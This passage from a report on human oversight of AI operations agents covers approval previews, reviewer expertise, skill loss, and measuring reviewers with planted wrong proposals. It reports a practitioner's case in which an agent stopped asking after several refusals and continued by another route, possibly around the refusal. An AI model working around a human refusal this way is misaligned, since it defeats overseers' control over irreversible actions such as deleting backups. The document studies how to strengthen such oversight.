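Reviewers also need a preview of the action's effects. Bilal and colleagues add that the approver should see the scope of the change, any failed checks, what remains uncertain, and the conditions that would trigger a rollback. All this has to be short, because 42.1% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes skip an agent's reasoning or stop reading it early when they lack time, are tired or have too much to read.

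Reviewers also need time, which is hardest to provide during an outage. If the agent can take reversible steps without approval, reviewers have more time for the irreversible ones. If nobody answers a request to delete something, the harness should keep waiting or cancel the action.

The reviewer must know the system well enough to notice a mistake that looks plausible. Bilal and colleagues suggest that junior operators may benefit from an agent's guidance but be less able to spot its errors, while experienced operators may detect subtler ones. If an agent proposes deleting backups, the reviewer should be someone who knows how the company would restore its data. That person should also run at least one independent check, such as testing that another backup restores correctly, because a reviewer who only rereads the agent's evidence may make the same mistake.

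Finally, a refusal has to still apply when the agent tries another approach. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. A reviewer must therefore be able to forbid an outcome, such as any deletion on the backup volume, as well as a single command. The reviewer's employer also has to accept the delays that refusals cause, because an engineer who gets blamed for every late release will soon start approving more.

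### Evidence from trained operators

None of these experiments tested engineers reviewing an agent's changes to a production system they were responsible for. Bilal and colleagues found no study devoted to how people oversee a working operations agent over a long period. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has no strong evidence for its advice to audit human approval gates. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about experts is a reason to doubt that training alone would fix the problem, but those experts did not work with language models.

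Engineers may also lose skill as agents take over more of the work. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that automation can leave people with only the rare, difficult cases and take away the routine practice they need to handle them. An engineer who hasn't restored a database for two years may be a poor judge of whether an agent is about to delete the wrong backup. Regular practice in staging would help maintain that skill.

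Operators therefore have to measure their own reviewers. *VITAL* (2026) recommends this for drug development, treating human review as a control that needs its own tests. The approval rate is a poor measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports one practitioner's rule that once people approve about 95% of an agent's requests for a type of action unchanged, the agent may stop asking about it, unless the action is irreversible or could do widespread damage. Claude Code's users approve 97% of all requests, so an agent could pass this test even if nobody read the requests.

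*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a better test, similar to Anthropic's study. The operator occasionally plants a wrong proposal among the real ones, such as a request to clear logs from the wrong volume, and the harness discards it even if the reviewer approves it. The share of planted proposals that the reviewer approves estimates the reviewer's miss rate. The operator should also check a sample of the real requests that the reviewer refused to see how many were safe.

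A useful estimate of how often reviewers catch bad proposals requires planting many of them. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but a team that plants two a week would need almost a year to plant 100.
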